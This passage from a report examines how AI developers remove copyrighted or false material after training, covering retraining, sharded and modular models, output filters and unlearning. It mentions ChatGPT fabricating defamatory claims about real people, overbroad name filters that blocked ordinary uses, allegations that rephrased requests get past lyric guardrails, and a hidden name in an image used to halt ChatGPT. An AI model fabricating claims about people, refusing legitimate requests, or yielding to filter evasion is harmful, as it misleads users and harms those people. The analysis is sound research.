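Suno could presumably afford this. It had more than 2 million paying subscribers and over $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February 2026, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). If v6 had cost as much as the text model above, that would have been about 3% of a year's revenue. The legal claims against the company are much larger. Round Hill, a music publisher that sued in August 2026, says its damages alone could approach or exceed $1 billion.

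A single complaint from a record company can also cover many recordings. Universal and Sony have listed more than 60,000 that they say Suno used. At that number, a $9 million retraining run would cost about $150 per recording. The premise that one complaint can't justify the cost of retraining is therefore much weaker when the complainant owns a large catalogue. An independent songwriter with a few dozen songs has no comparable leverage unless she can join with others.

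### What the new models may have inherited

By 18 September, Universal and Sony had sued again, this time over v6 (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). They object to the "user data" that Suno combined with the licensed music. Suno's service generates two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. The company told Music Business Worldwide that it had used these preferences, not audio that users uploaded. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" (quoted in MusicRadar's *Suno’s v6 is not a fresh start*), arguing that both the preferences and the songs behind them exist only because Suno had copied their recordings.

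However a court rules, the labels have identified a real obstacle to removal in the strict sense. A preference is a choice between two recordings, and developers commonly train on the preferred one or on scores from another model trained on such pairs. Either way, the new model could pick up something the old one learned from a Universal recording. That would probably be general information about what listeners enjoy, and seldom a particular melody, but Suno has not described its method in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

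Bogen and colleagues argue that retraining is effective only if the developer gives up the benefits of existing models that learned from the disputed data. Suno gave up its old models but kept some of what it had learned from them, which Brody gave as one reason v6 was better. A developer that retrained a chatbot without one songwriter's lyrics would also be tempted to reuse what the old model had learned. Fine-tuning the new chatbot on the old one's best answers could bring back some of her lines.

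The second suit is undecided. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause it until the court makes key rulings in the first, according to *AI Music Startup Wants Labels' Second IP Suit Paused* (Muyskens, 2026). The first suit concerns the training of Suno's earlier models, so retiring them did not end it.

### What the replacement meant for users

Suno calls v6 its best model yet, but MusicRadar's *I'm cancelling my subscription* describes an overwhelmingly negative response from users, who complained of muffled sound, buried vocals and generic songs. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and many asked for the old models back.

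These complaints come from online posts, which satisfied users had less reason to write. Some users blamed the smaller training set, while Brody maintained that much of a model's quality comes from its design and tuning. Suno changed the data and the technology together, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects. Removing only a few songwriters' work would change the data far less, but it would still require a new training run, and customers may notice differences unrelated to the missing songs.

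Suno still needs its filters with the new training data. Brody told Axios that the company continues to block users from directly requesting a song that imitates a known artist or an existing song. Licensing can increase the need for this block, because a model trained on Warner's catalogue may be able to imitate Warner's artists.

### Udio's slower transition

When the record companies sued Suno, they also sued Udio, a rival music generator. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner did a month later. Universal and Udio agreed to build a licensed music platform together. That is a broader commitment than retraining a model, and it doesn't by itself specify what happens to the old one. In mid-July 2026 the new subscription service had not yet launched, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio taps content-security BuyDRM to secure its AI music ‘walled garden’* (2026).

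Sony has not settled. It sued Udio for a second time in July (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). A judge had refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to its first case, which covers 333 works.

When Universal settled, it said that Udio would add filters and fingerprinting before the updated product launched, and would keep generated songs inside a "walled garden", where users can play them but can't download them or distribute them elsewhere. Universal had enough bargaining power to negotiate a new platform, but it still relied on output controls in the meantime.

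## Ways of training that make later removal cheaper

When Suno agreed to do without Universal's and Sony's recordings, it had to train a new model from scratch. A developer that expects complaints after training can prepare by building a model from parts, so that it can delete or retrain one part without changing the rest. Researchers have tried several such designs since 2019, which differ in how small a part the developer can delete and what the developer must know about the data before training.

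### Separate models for separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, so that each document is in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
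3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, every model gives an answer and the majority wins.

To delete a document, the developer goes back to the copy of the model saved just before training on the document's slice and continues training from there without the document. The other models were never trained on it, so they can stay as they are. This is removal in the strict sense, because training without the document from the start could have produced the same models.

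With 20 shards, deleting one document affects 5% of them. But further requests will mostly fall in other shards. If a developer has to delete K documents, spread at random over S shards, the expected share of shards it must retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

The table applies this to 20 shards and the $9 million training run from the previous section. It leaves out slicing, which speeds up a single deletion by at most 1.5 times on average.

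| Documents to delete | Shards affected | Cost of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $450,000 |
| 10 | 40% | $3.6 million |
| 50 | 92% | $8.3 million |
| 200 | over 99.9% | $9 million |

One complaint could cover all of these documents. If the songwriter has 40 songs and each appears on five websites, the developer must delete 200 documents and saves almost nothing.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops reducing retraining after about three deletion requests per shard, or 60 requests for 20 shards. They considered this enough because people ask to delete only about one item in a million. But the limit depends on the number of shards, not the size of the dataset. At that request rate, a developer with a billion documents would have to delete 1,000 of them, well above the limit for 20 shards.

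A developer could use more shards, but each model would then learn from less data. The paper measured the effect on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. With 20 shards, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from pictures of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories of pictures, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

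In a test with ten shards, starting every shard from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss to under one point. This method wouldn't help the songwriter if her lyrics were in the public data.

Majority voting also doesn't suit a chatbot, because 20 models will rarely write the same sentence. When generating artificial data, *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) avoided this problem by pooling the samples from every model, but a chatbot's user wants one answer. A developer could average the models' predictions for each next token, but would then have to run all 20 models at once. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still tests SISA on classifiers rather than chatbots, and removes a whole category at a time.

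### A text store outside the model

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) presents SILO, a language model whose parameters were trained only on text in the public domain or under permissive licences. Riskier text, which is copyrighted or private, is kept in a separate store that the model retrieves from only when it is in use.

The store has an entry for every token. Each entry pairs the token with a numerical summary of the words before it. As the model writes, it looks up the entries whose preceding words most resemble its own text so far, and combines two predictions:

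P(next token) = λ · P(from the parameters) + (1 − λ) · P(from the store)

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Once the developer deletes an entry, it can't contribute to any later prediction, and no retraining is necessary.

This works well for the songwriter's lyrics because the developer doesn't need to know her name before training and can search the store for her lines when she complains. Until then, the store may make it easier for the model to recite them, because the model uses it to look up which word came next in existing text.

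The paper measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Across eight kinds of text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 19.0 without the store and 12.0 with it. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, averaged 11.3. The store helped least with books, where perplexity fell only from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with 12.6 for Pythia. These results somewhat overstate the design's benefit, because each kind of text had its own matching store, while a chatbot would need one store for everything.

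SILO also depends on correct licence labels. If a programmer pasted a chorus into freely licensed code, it would end up in the parameters, which the developer can't edit. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, and they did not specifically filter personal information out of the permissive text. The phone number of someone in Susan's position could therefore end up in the parameters too.

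### Experts that a developer can leave out

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps removable material in the model's parameters, but in separate parts. It starts with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. The owner of another dataset can copy some of this model's layers and train only the copy, which becomes an "expert" on the owner's data. The finished model combines the public model with all the experts, and a component called a router chooses which of them process each token. Nobody has to train the experts together, because each was trained to work alongside the same unchanged public model.

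To leave out a dataset, the developer drops its expert and the router's entry for it. When the researchers dropped the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks.

The largest FlexOlmo model had 37 billion parameters, of which it used 20 billion at a time. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a conventional model trained on all the data together with twice as much computation. When computation was equal, the conventional model was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3. Both FlexOlmo and the conventional models outperformed the public model alone, which scored 36.9.

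The FlexOlmo paper also tested extraction on 10,000 mathematical documents by giving the model the opening of each and checking whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. With the mathematics expert included, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents. The public model, which had not trained on them, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because those continuations were predictable.

The experts are far too large for the songwriter's case. Each was trained on 50 billion tokens from a whole field, such as news, code or creative writing. If her songs were in the creative writing expert's training data, the developer would have to drop every other writer's work along with hers, or retrain the expert without her songs. Retraining it would take only a twentieth as many tokens as the public model needed, but that is still a lot of training to resolve one complaint.

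She couldn't have an expert of her own either, because her 40 songs are only about 16,000 tokens, too little to train one. Even the lyrics of 60,000 songs, roughly the number of recordings Universal and Sony listed in their case against Suno, would total about 24 million tokens, or one two-thousandth of what each expert was trained on. Dropping an expert also wouldn't remove what the model learned from any quotations of her songs in the public text.

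### Neurons reserved for repeated text

Models tend to memorise text that they are trained on many times. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this tendency to separate exact wording from general skill. In the main design, 70% of the neurons (small computing units) in certain layers process every text, and the other 30% serve as "sinks". Each text has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks whenever the text appears.

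When a text repeats in the training data, training on other texts between repetitions partly erases its exact wording from the shared neurons. The neurons assigned to that text, called sinks, change less often, so the wording builds up there. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

The researchers tried this on models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with some children's stories repeated in the training data. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories much better than new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new text about as well as ordinary models. But some memorisation remained, and the researchers did not test whether a determined user could extract it.

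The developer needs to know only which texts are copies of each other, not who will complain. It could delete the sinks before release, which would prevent some complaints. But this would also weaken the model's memory of texts that users may want it to recite, such as national anthems. Deleting only the songwriter's sinks would be difficult, because there are far more texts than sinks, so many texts share each sink.

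Copies of lyrics are harder to find than copies of whole stories because many pages quote only a chorus, so the developer would have to match passages instead of pages. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had a wrong identifier, but it worked poorly at 50%. Even if the developer found every copy, the method would suppress the lyrics rather than remove them, because the shared neurons also learn from her songs.

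### Controlling which parameters learn from which data

Each training example produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the parameters that would improve the model's prediction. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a developer blocks some of these changes so that chosen data mainly affects one region of the model. The developer later deletes that region and briefly trains the rest of the model to repair the damage.

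In one experiment, researchers trained a model of 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more than retraining without the labelled ones. They attribute this to "absorption", in which a region of the model that has learned to predict the labelled stories also helps to predict similar unlabelled ones, so the rest of the model has less to learn from them.

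The method reduced quality on the other stories, and the reduction grew as more data was routed. In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region at first worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of biological text. A brief repair reversed most of the harm to ordinary text, but the model remained noticeably worse at biological text, even after some retraining on it.

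Ghosal and colleagues had similar trouble when they applied gradient masking to repeated stories. Their model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and deleting the neurons set aside for those stories hurt its general ability because the remaining neurons had come to depend on them.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, the successor to gradient routing. In one step, the developer switches off the removable region while training the model on some of the data they want to keep. This should reduce the dependence, because the rest of the model learns to work without that region.

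The researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text, and then removed the model's knowledge of biology. It had less knowledge of biology than models of the same general ability trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The method reduced general quality by about as much as training with 5% or 6% less computation would. On a $9 million run, that loss costs the developer about $500,000, even if no one complains.

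An experiment with a smaller model, trained on English and Spanish stories, measured how much knowledge from unlabelled material ended up outside the region. The researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Shilov and colleagues nevertheless call their results a proof of concept, because their models are tiny by current standards.

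For the songwriter, the developer would have to assign a region of the model to her songs before training. Absorption might then draw in some quotations the developer had failed to label, but it might also draw in other material. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal signals, the words most closely associated with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". A region for one folk singer could presumably collect parts of other folk singers' work in the same way, though this kind of spillover matters less when the target is all of biology.

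Her face is a harder case because researchers tested all these generative designs mainly on text. The nearest result for pictures comes from Cloud and colleagues, who trained a small network to compress and redraw handwritten digits. They confined the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the network's internal code, and a decoder given only the other half could not redraw them. Every picture had a label giving its digit, so to do the same for the songwriter, the developer would have to find and label photographs of her before she objected.

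### What a developer can know before training

Labels are less useful when complaints arrive late. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where some users were more likely to request deletion. Grouping the data by how likely users were to make a request reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer of generative models could make similar guesses from opt-outs and earlier complaints, though not in a case like Holmen's.

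SILO and memorization sinks are better suited to complaints that arrive after training, because a developer can check licences and look for duplicates without guessing who will object. With FlexOlmo or gradient routing, the developer could use a broad label such as "song lyrics", but then deleting one songwriter's work would mean deleting everyone's.

These designs mostly don't help with a model that developers have already trained the ordinary way. Developers can attach a store or a new expert to such a model, as Shi and colleagues did with one that had seen 4 trillion tokens, but they can remove only what they added. Some newer methods try to move knowledge the model already has into a removable part. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this for hazardous knowledge in a model made of experts. Further training writes the knowledge into designated experts, while the original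 experts train on general data without the designated ones, so that their copy of the knowledge fades.

This could in principle begin after a complaint arrives. But the method does not change the layers that all the experts share, so whatever those layers learned from the material stays in the model, and the material is not strictly removed. The method also targets a broad domain, and moving one songwriter's lyrics may work differently.

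Anyone can download models built on two of the generative designs. The SILO team released its models for research in 2023, and the FlexOlmo team did the same in 2025 with a model that has seven experts. But as with the first Stable Diffusion, people who have downloaded an expert can keep using it after the data's owner withdraws.

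## Filters and refusals as the first response

When the songwriter complains about a model trained in the ordinary way, the developer can't simply delete what the model learned from her lyrics. The developer can instead tell the model not to recite them, train it to refuse, or check its answers with separate software. The third premise of the usual case is that developers fix the finished model, and these are the quickest ways to do it.

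### How the measures work

A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) quotes an instruction in Microsoft's Bing Chat prompt not to reply with "content that violates copyrights for books, news articles, or song lyrics". A developer can add such a line within minutes. But the model has to recognise a protected lyric by itself, and it sometimes ignores the instruction.

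Trained refusals take longer to add than filters. The developer collects examples in which a user asks for lyrics and the model declines, fine-tunes the model on them, and then tests whether it has started to refuse harmless requests too. The refusal becomes part of the model's parameters, so it also works in products that other businesses build on the model.

A prompt filter screens requests before they reach the model. It can be a list of forbidden phrases or a second model that classifies requests. Blocking a request this way avoids the computation needed to generate an answer, but the filter checks only the request. If a user asks for a wedding song and the chatbot happens to produce the songwriter's chorus, the filter can't catch it because nothing in the request refers to that chorus.

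An output filter checks the answer instead. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and the surrounding code with public code on GitHub, in stretches of about 150 characters, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. A developer who has such a filter can cover a new work by adding an entry to the list the filter checks against.

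Developers can also intervene while the model is writing. A decoding rule changes how the software picks each token from the model's predictions. MemFree, a rule from 2023, works as follows:

1. The developer makes a blocklist of every run of n consecutive tokens in the protected texts.
2. The model proposes its likeliest next token.
3. If that token would complete a run on the blocklist, the software rejects it and tries the next likeliest.
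4. It repeats the check until a token passes.

With n set to 10, the chatbot could write nine tokens of the songwriter's chorus in a row but not the tenth.

Wei and colleagues also tested a rule they call R-CAD, which looks up the blocked passage most similar to the current text. The model then predicts the next token twice, with and without that passage in view, and the software combines the scores:

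new score = (1 + α) · score without the passage − α · score with the passage

Tokens that the passage makes likelier lose points, and the number α sets how many.

System prompts and MemFree have an advantage over any change to the training data because they also apply to text the chatbot finds through a web search. If the songwriter releases an album after training ends, the developer can still add its lyrics to the blocklist.

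### What a filter has to store

How much a filter has to store depends on what it blocks. A short string is enough to block a name, but to build a blocklist for lyrics, the developer needs the full text at least once.

It doesn't always need to keep that text in readable form. Wei and colleagues stored MemFree's blocklist in a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at zero. Software converts each run of tokens into several positions in the row and sets those bits to one. To check a new run, it calculates the positions again. If any of those bits is still zero, the run is not on the list, and if all are one, it almost certainly is. Nobody can read the lyrics from the bits, but changing a single token changes the positions, so the filter no longer finds a match.

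Methods that tolerate more variation usually need more of the original material. R-CAD has to keep the blocked passages themselves because the model takes them as input. A filter for an artist's style would probably need a classifier trained on the artist's pictures.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

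ChatGPT failed on these names because of a hard-coded filter outside the model. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models. The filter checked answers as well as questions. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quotes him saying that ChatGPT also failed if his name was the answer to a question.

Ars Technica traces the filter to Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. The company agreed to filter out the false statements before the deadline, in April 2023. This was much faster than replacing a model, which took Suno ten months. But a filter on Hood's name also blocks the true story about him, and this one did not cover the API, so another company's chatbot that used the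 API could still have repeated the false claim.

It is less clear how the other names got onto the list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he said that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation, yet ChatGPT answered questions about him normally. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that the filter was known to have originated in the Hood settlement. OpenAI explained only one case, telling The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake.

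OpenAI lifted that block by 3 December, about a week after the first questions appeared on Reddit. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still triggered the error after the fix. The reports date from that month, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still blocks any of the five.

The filter also disrupted uses that had nothing to do with the people it named. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the words "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a maths equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. Every error message also revealed that a name was on the list, so people who may have wanted less attention ended up in news stories.

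### Artists' names in image and music generators

Some image and music generators, including Suno's, also refuse direct requests to imitate a known artist. OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 describes refusing prompts that ask for the style of a living artist, supported by a list of names that the company would update. It is unclear whether OpenAI's newer image models follow the same rule.

A list of names suits Rutkowski's case quite well, because users put his name in their prompts. It doesn't catch a prompt that describes his dragons and lighting without naming him.

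### The lyric guardrails in Concord v. Anthropic

The best-documented lyric filter belongs to Anthropic. In October 2023, music publishers including Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued the company, alleging that it had trained its chatbot Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued.

The two sides settled one part of that request in an agreement that the court approved in January 2025 and can enforce. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to the text input and output of future models and products. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers notify Anthropic that the guardrails aren't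 blocking their lyrics, it must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining when and how it will address the problem or stating clearly that it will not.

The agreement left open whether Anthropic may train future models on the lyrics. The publishers also asked for an order against that, but Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025. According to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*, she found the request poorly defined because its list of about 500 songs was only "illustrative", and wrote that retraining released models "could impose unforeseeable costs". Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that she also found that money could compensate for any harm. Both sides could therefore accept a filter early in this dispute, but not retraining. The ruling applied only while the case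 was pending, so it doesn't settle what a court might order at the end.

Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the guardrails as "after-the-fact". It divides the outputs the publishers object to into lyrics users asked for directly, lyrics that appeared in response to other prompts, and "new" lyrics based on the publishers' songs. A filter for long matches should be able to catch the first two kinds. It would miss many of the new lyrics, which may share a structure or an idea with the original but no long run of words.

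The case was still open in early November 2026. Lee heard arguments about the training on 21 October but did not rule, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. Atkins (2026) reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'* that Lee complained at another hearing nine days later that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

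Other rightsholders say the guardrails leave gaps. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) describes a suit filed on 23 October by the owners of 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded. The owners allege that Anthropic's filters "cover only a narrow subset of commercially prominent songs" and that rephrasing a request gets past them. They also say that Claude, when asked to rewrite songs for a modern audience, kept the structure and hooks of the originals. Anthropic disputes the claims, and no court has ruled on them. If the first allegation is true, the filters may not cover the songwriter's lesser-known songs. She also couldn't use the notice procedure in the Concord agreement, which covers only songs that the publishers in that case own or control.

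### CoTaEval, a comparison of takedown methods

Companies rarely publish how well their filters work. Wei and colleagues built CoTaEval to compare methods that anyone can test, and describe it as the first evaluation of its kind. They gave a model the opening of a blocked passage and measured how closely its continuation resembled the original, using eight measures ranging from exact wording to overall meaning.

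In one set of tests they fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on news articles to make it memorise them. In another they placed the blocked passage in the prompt, as a web search would. They also asked the model questions about the blocked articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts and a good blocking method should leave them available.

The main result is a win rate, the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a random passage and measure. It ranks the methods but does not show how much protected text gets through. The table gives the results for memorised articles. "Random noise" means random changes to the scores of the most likely tokens.

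| Method | Win rate | Score on questions about blocked articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5, or 5.7 when active | 0.53 |

Three of the four unlearning methods tested, which change the model's parameters, had win rates above 60%, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly than it did with the system prompt.

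MemFree did only slightly better than no safeguard because it looks for exact matches. When the software rejected a token, the next most likely one was often a misspelling, an extra space or a new line. The model then continued the article, and the filter found no match even though a reader would have recognized the text.

R-CAD didn't affect the answers when it found no blocked passage. When the researchers supplied the relevant passage every time, the score fell to 5.7. R-CAD also roughly halved the model's speed, which would be expensive for a service with millions of users.

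The ranking depended on the model. When the blocked news article was in the prompt, the system prompt beat MemFree by 59.1% to 45.7% on the 7-billion-parameter model, but MemFree won by 62.8% to 28.4% on the 70-billion-parameter version. So a developer can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones probably follow instructions more reliably. The study also tested each method separately, whereas companies combine several, and it used news and books instead of lyrics. Its conclusion that no method did well on every measure may be too pessimistic for current products. Bogen and colleagues nevertheless reach a similar view by argument. They think output filters are unlikely to achieve perfect legal compliance because a generative model, like a personal computer, has more uses than anyone can anticipate.

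### One violation in 100,000 requests

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes if violations are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 would lead a chatbot to reproduce protected lyrics. The filter catches 95% of these violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless answers. These rates are invented for illustration. For a billion requests, they give:

| | Number | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
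| Violations | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless answers | 999,990,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 998,990,000 |

The chance that a blocked answer really was a violation is

P(violation | blocked) = p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of requests that lead to violations, c is the share of violations caught and f is the false alarm rate. Here it is about 0.9%, so the filter blocks roughly 105 harmless answers for every violation it stops.

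The developer could send every blocked answer to a second, slower check. If that check confirms 95% of the real violations and only 1% of the false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first filter's, the number of harmless answers blocked falls from about a million to about 10,000. But the violations that get through rise from 500 to 975. A songwriter concerned about violations and a company concerned about annoying users would disagree about whether the second check is an improvement.

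False alarm rates vary greatly with the type of filter. Two unrelated texts seldom share a run of 30 words, so a filter that blocks text only when it finds such a run will rarely block anything by accident. But it will miss a verse with one changed word in every line. A filter that looks for shorter runs will catch more of these altered copies, but it will also block more ordinary phrases.

### Namesakes and quotation

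False alarms mostly affect people with a good reason to use the blocked words. Hundreds or thousands of people may share the name David Mayer, Ars Technica noted, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. If a name is common, almost everything the filter blocks may be about someone other than the person who complained. A developer could reduce false alarms by blocking the name only when it appears near the false claim, such as "Hood" near "bribery", but that would still block accurate accounts of the bribery Hood exposed.

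Filters on lyrics can also block legitimate quotation. A critic who wants help with a review may need to quote two lines of the chorus. The songwriter may paste in a verse and ask the chatbot to fix a rhyme, and a filter that compares only text cannot detect that the words are hers. In CoTaEval, MemFree lowered the larger model's score on questions about blocked news articles from 59.5 to 51.4, apparently in part because correct answers share phrases with the articles.

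People affected by an overbroad filter can do little to get it fixed. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that OpenAI first defamed him and then erased him, and says that Zittrain never asked for a block either. He suggests there could be a right to be known, but acknowledges that American law has no established precedent for one. Without liability, he argues, executives may have little reason to correct such blocks. Companies have more reason to block too much than too little, because reproducing lyrics risks a lawsuit, while refusing to discuss a law professor mostly risks some bad press.

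## Unlearning in text models and concept erasure in image models

When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filter or system prompt, so a lasting constraint has to be in the parameters themselves. Developers can put one there by unlearning, which researchers call concept erasure when the target is a style, person or object in an image model.

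### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the method's objective as minimizing

L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x.

Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. In ordinary training the loss can't fall below zero, so the changes shrink as the model's predictions improve. In gradient ascent, cutting a lyric's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier, each step keeps moving the parameters by a roughly constant amount even after the model has stopped predicting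 the unwanted answer.

The extra steps don't help the songwriter, and they damage other abilities that depend on the same parameters. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) give the example of a character in the novels saying "Hello. My name is Harry". Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" there mostly makes it worse at using the words "my name is". The same could happen with a chorus, since lyrics also consist largely of ordinary phrases.

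Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, general ability soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. In the smallest test, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. A developer could stop training at the best step, but that step varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

### How negative preference optimization slows the damage

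Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones, which here are the songwriter's lyrics. It minimizes

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β), with r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref is the original model and β is a positive constant. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the lyric becomes less likely. Because of the added 1 inside the logarithm, the loss can't fall below zero.

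Each NPO update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

If β is 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the lyric is ten times less likely than before, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. Text the model has already forgotten therefore has little further effect. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

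NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent but, with the constants set to 1, only about double it under NPO.

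The researchers tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained a model on all the authors, made it unlearn some of them, and compared it with a model trained only on the rest. When the model had to unlearn 10% of the authors, only NPO let it pass a statistical test of similarity to the comparison model while keeping most of its general ability. NPO needed a "retain" term, which continues ordinary training on material the model should keep.

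Passing that test means the researchers found no significant difference between the two models, which doesn't prove that they are the same. After NPO, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong facts. This is harmless for fictional people, but for Holmen it would only replace one false claim with another.

### The attempt to forget Harry Potter

The best-known unlearning experiment came from Microsoft in October 2023. Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter novels, and believed theirs was the first effective technique for generative language models. Instead of only pushing the original words down, they gave the model other words to predict:

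1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to write about Harry Potter.
2. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms and suggest a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch".
3. They put the replacements into the text and recorded which next words the original model then predicted.
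4. They lowered the score of any word that the specially trained copy favoured more strongly than the original did.
5. They fine-tuned the original model to predict the resulting generic words when it read the real text.

The fourth step uses the formula

generic score = original score − α · max(0, copy's score − original score)

with α set to 5. The formula alone did little, and the model still knew who Harry's best friends were. The replacements alone could match the full method's forgetting, but with more damage to general ability.

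The final fine-tuning took one or two GPU-hours, compared with 184,000 for pretraining. On 300 prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model now called him a British actor, writer and director. Accuracy on a test of science questions fell only from 44.0% to 41.4%.

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. When asked for fictional schools, the model still named Hogwarts, though it attributed it to a different series. They judged that none of the leaks revealed anything that could be learned only by reading the books. They also warned that their prompts might miss leaks that a determined tester would find, and published the model so that others could test it.

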